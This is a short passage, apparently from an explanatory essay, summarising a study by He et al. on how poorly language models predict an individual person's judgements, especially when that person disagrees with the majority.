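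An AI judge also doesn't know what the woman with the garden prompt wanted, and examples of a person's earlier judgements help only a little. He et al. gave language models such examples and asked them to predict that person's next answer from three options. When the person disagreed with the majority, the models were right about 36 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding the person's spoken reasons to the examples improved overall accuracy, while adding their clicks and viewing times made the predictions worse. Recording the reasons took about five times as long as recording the clicks and viewing times.
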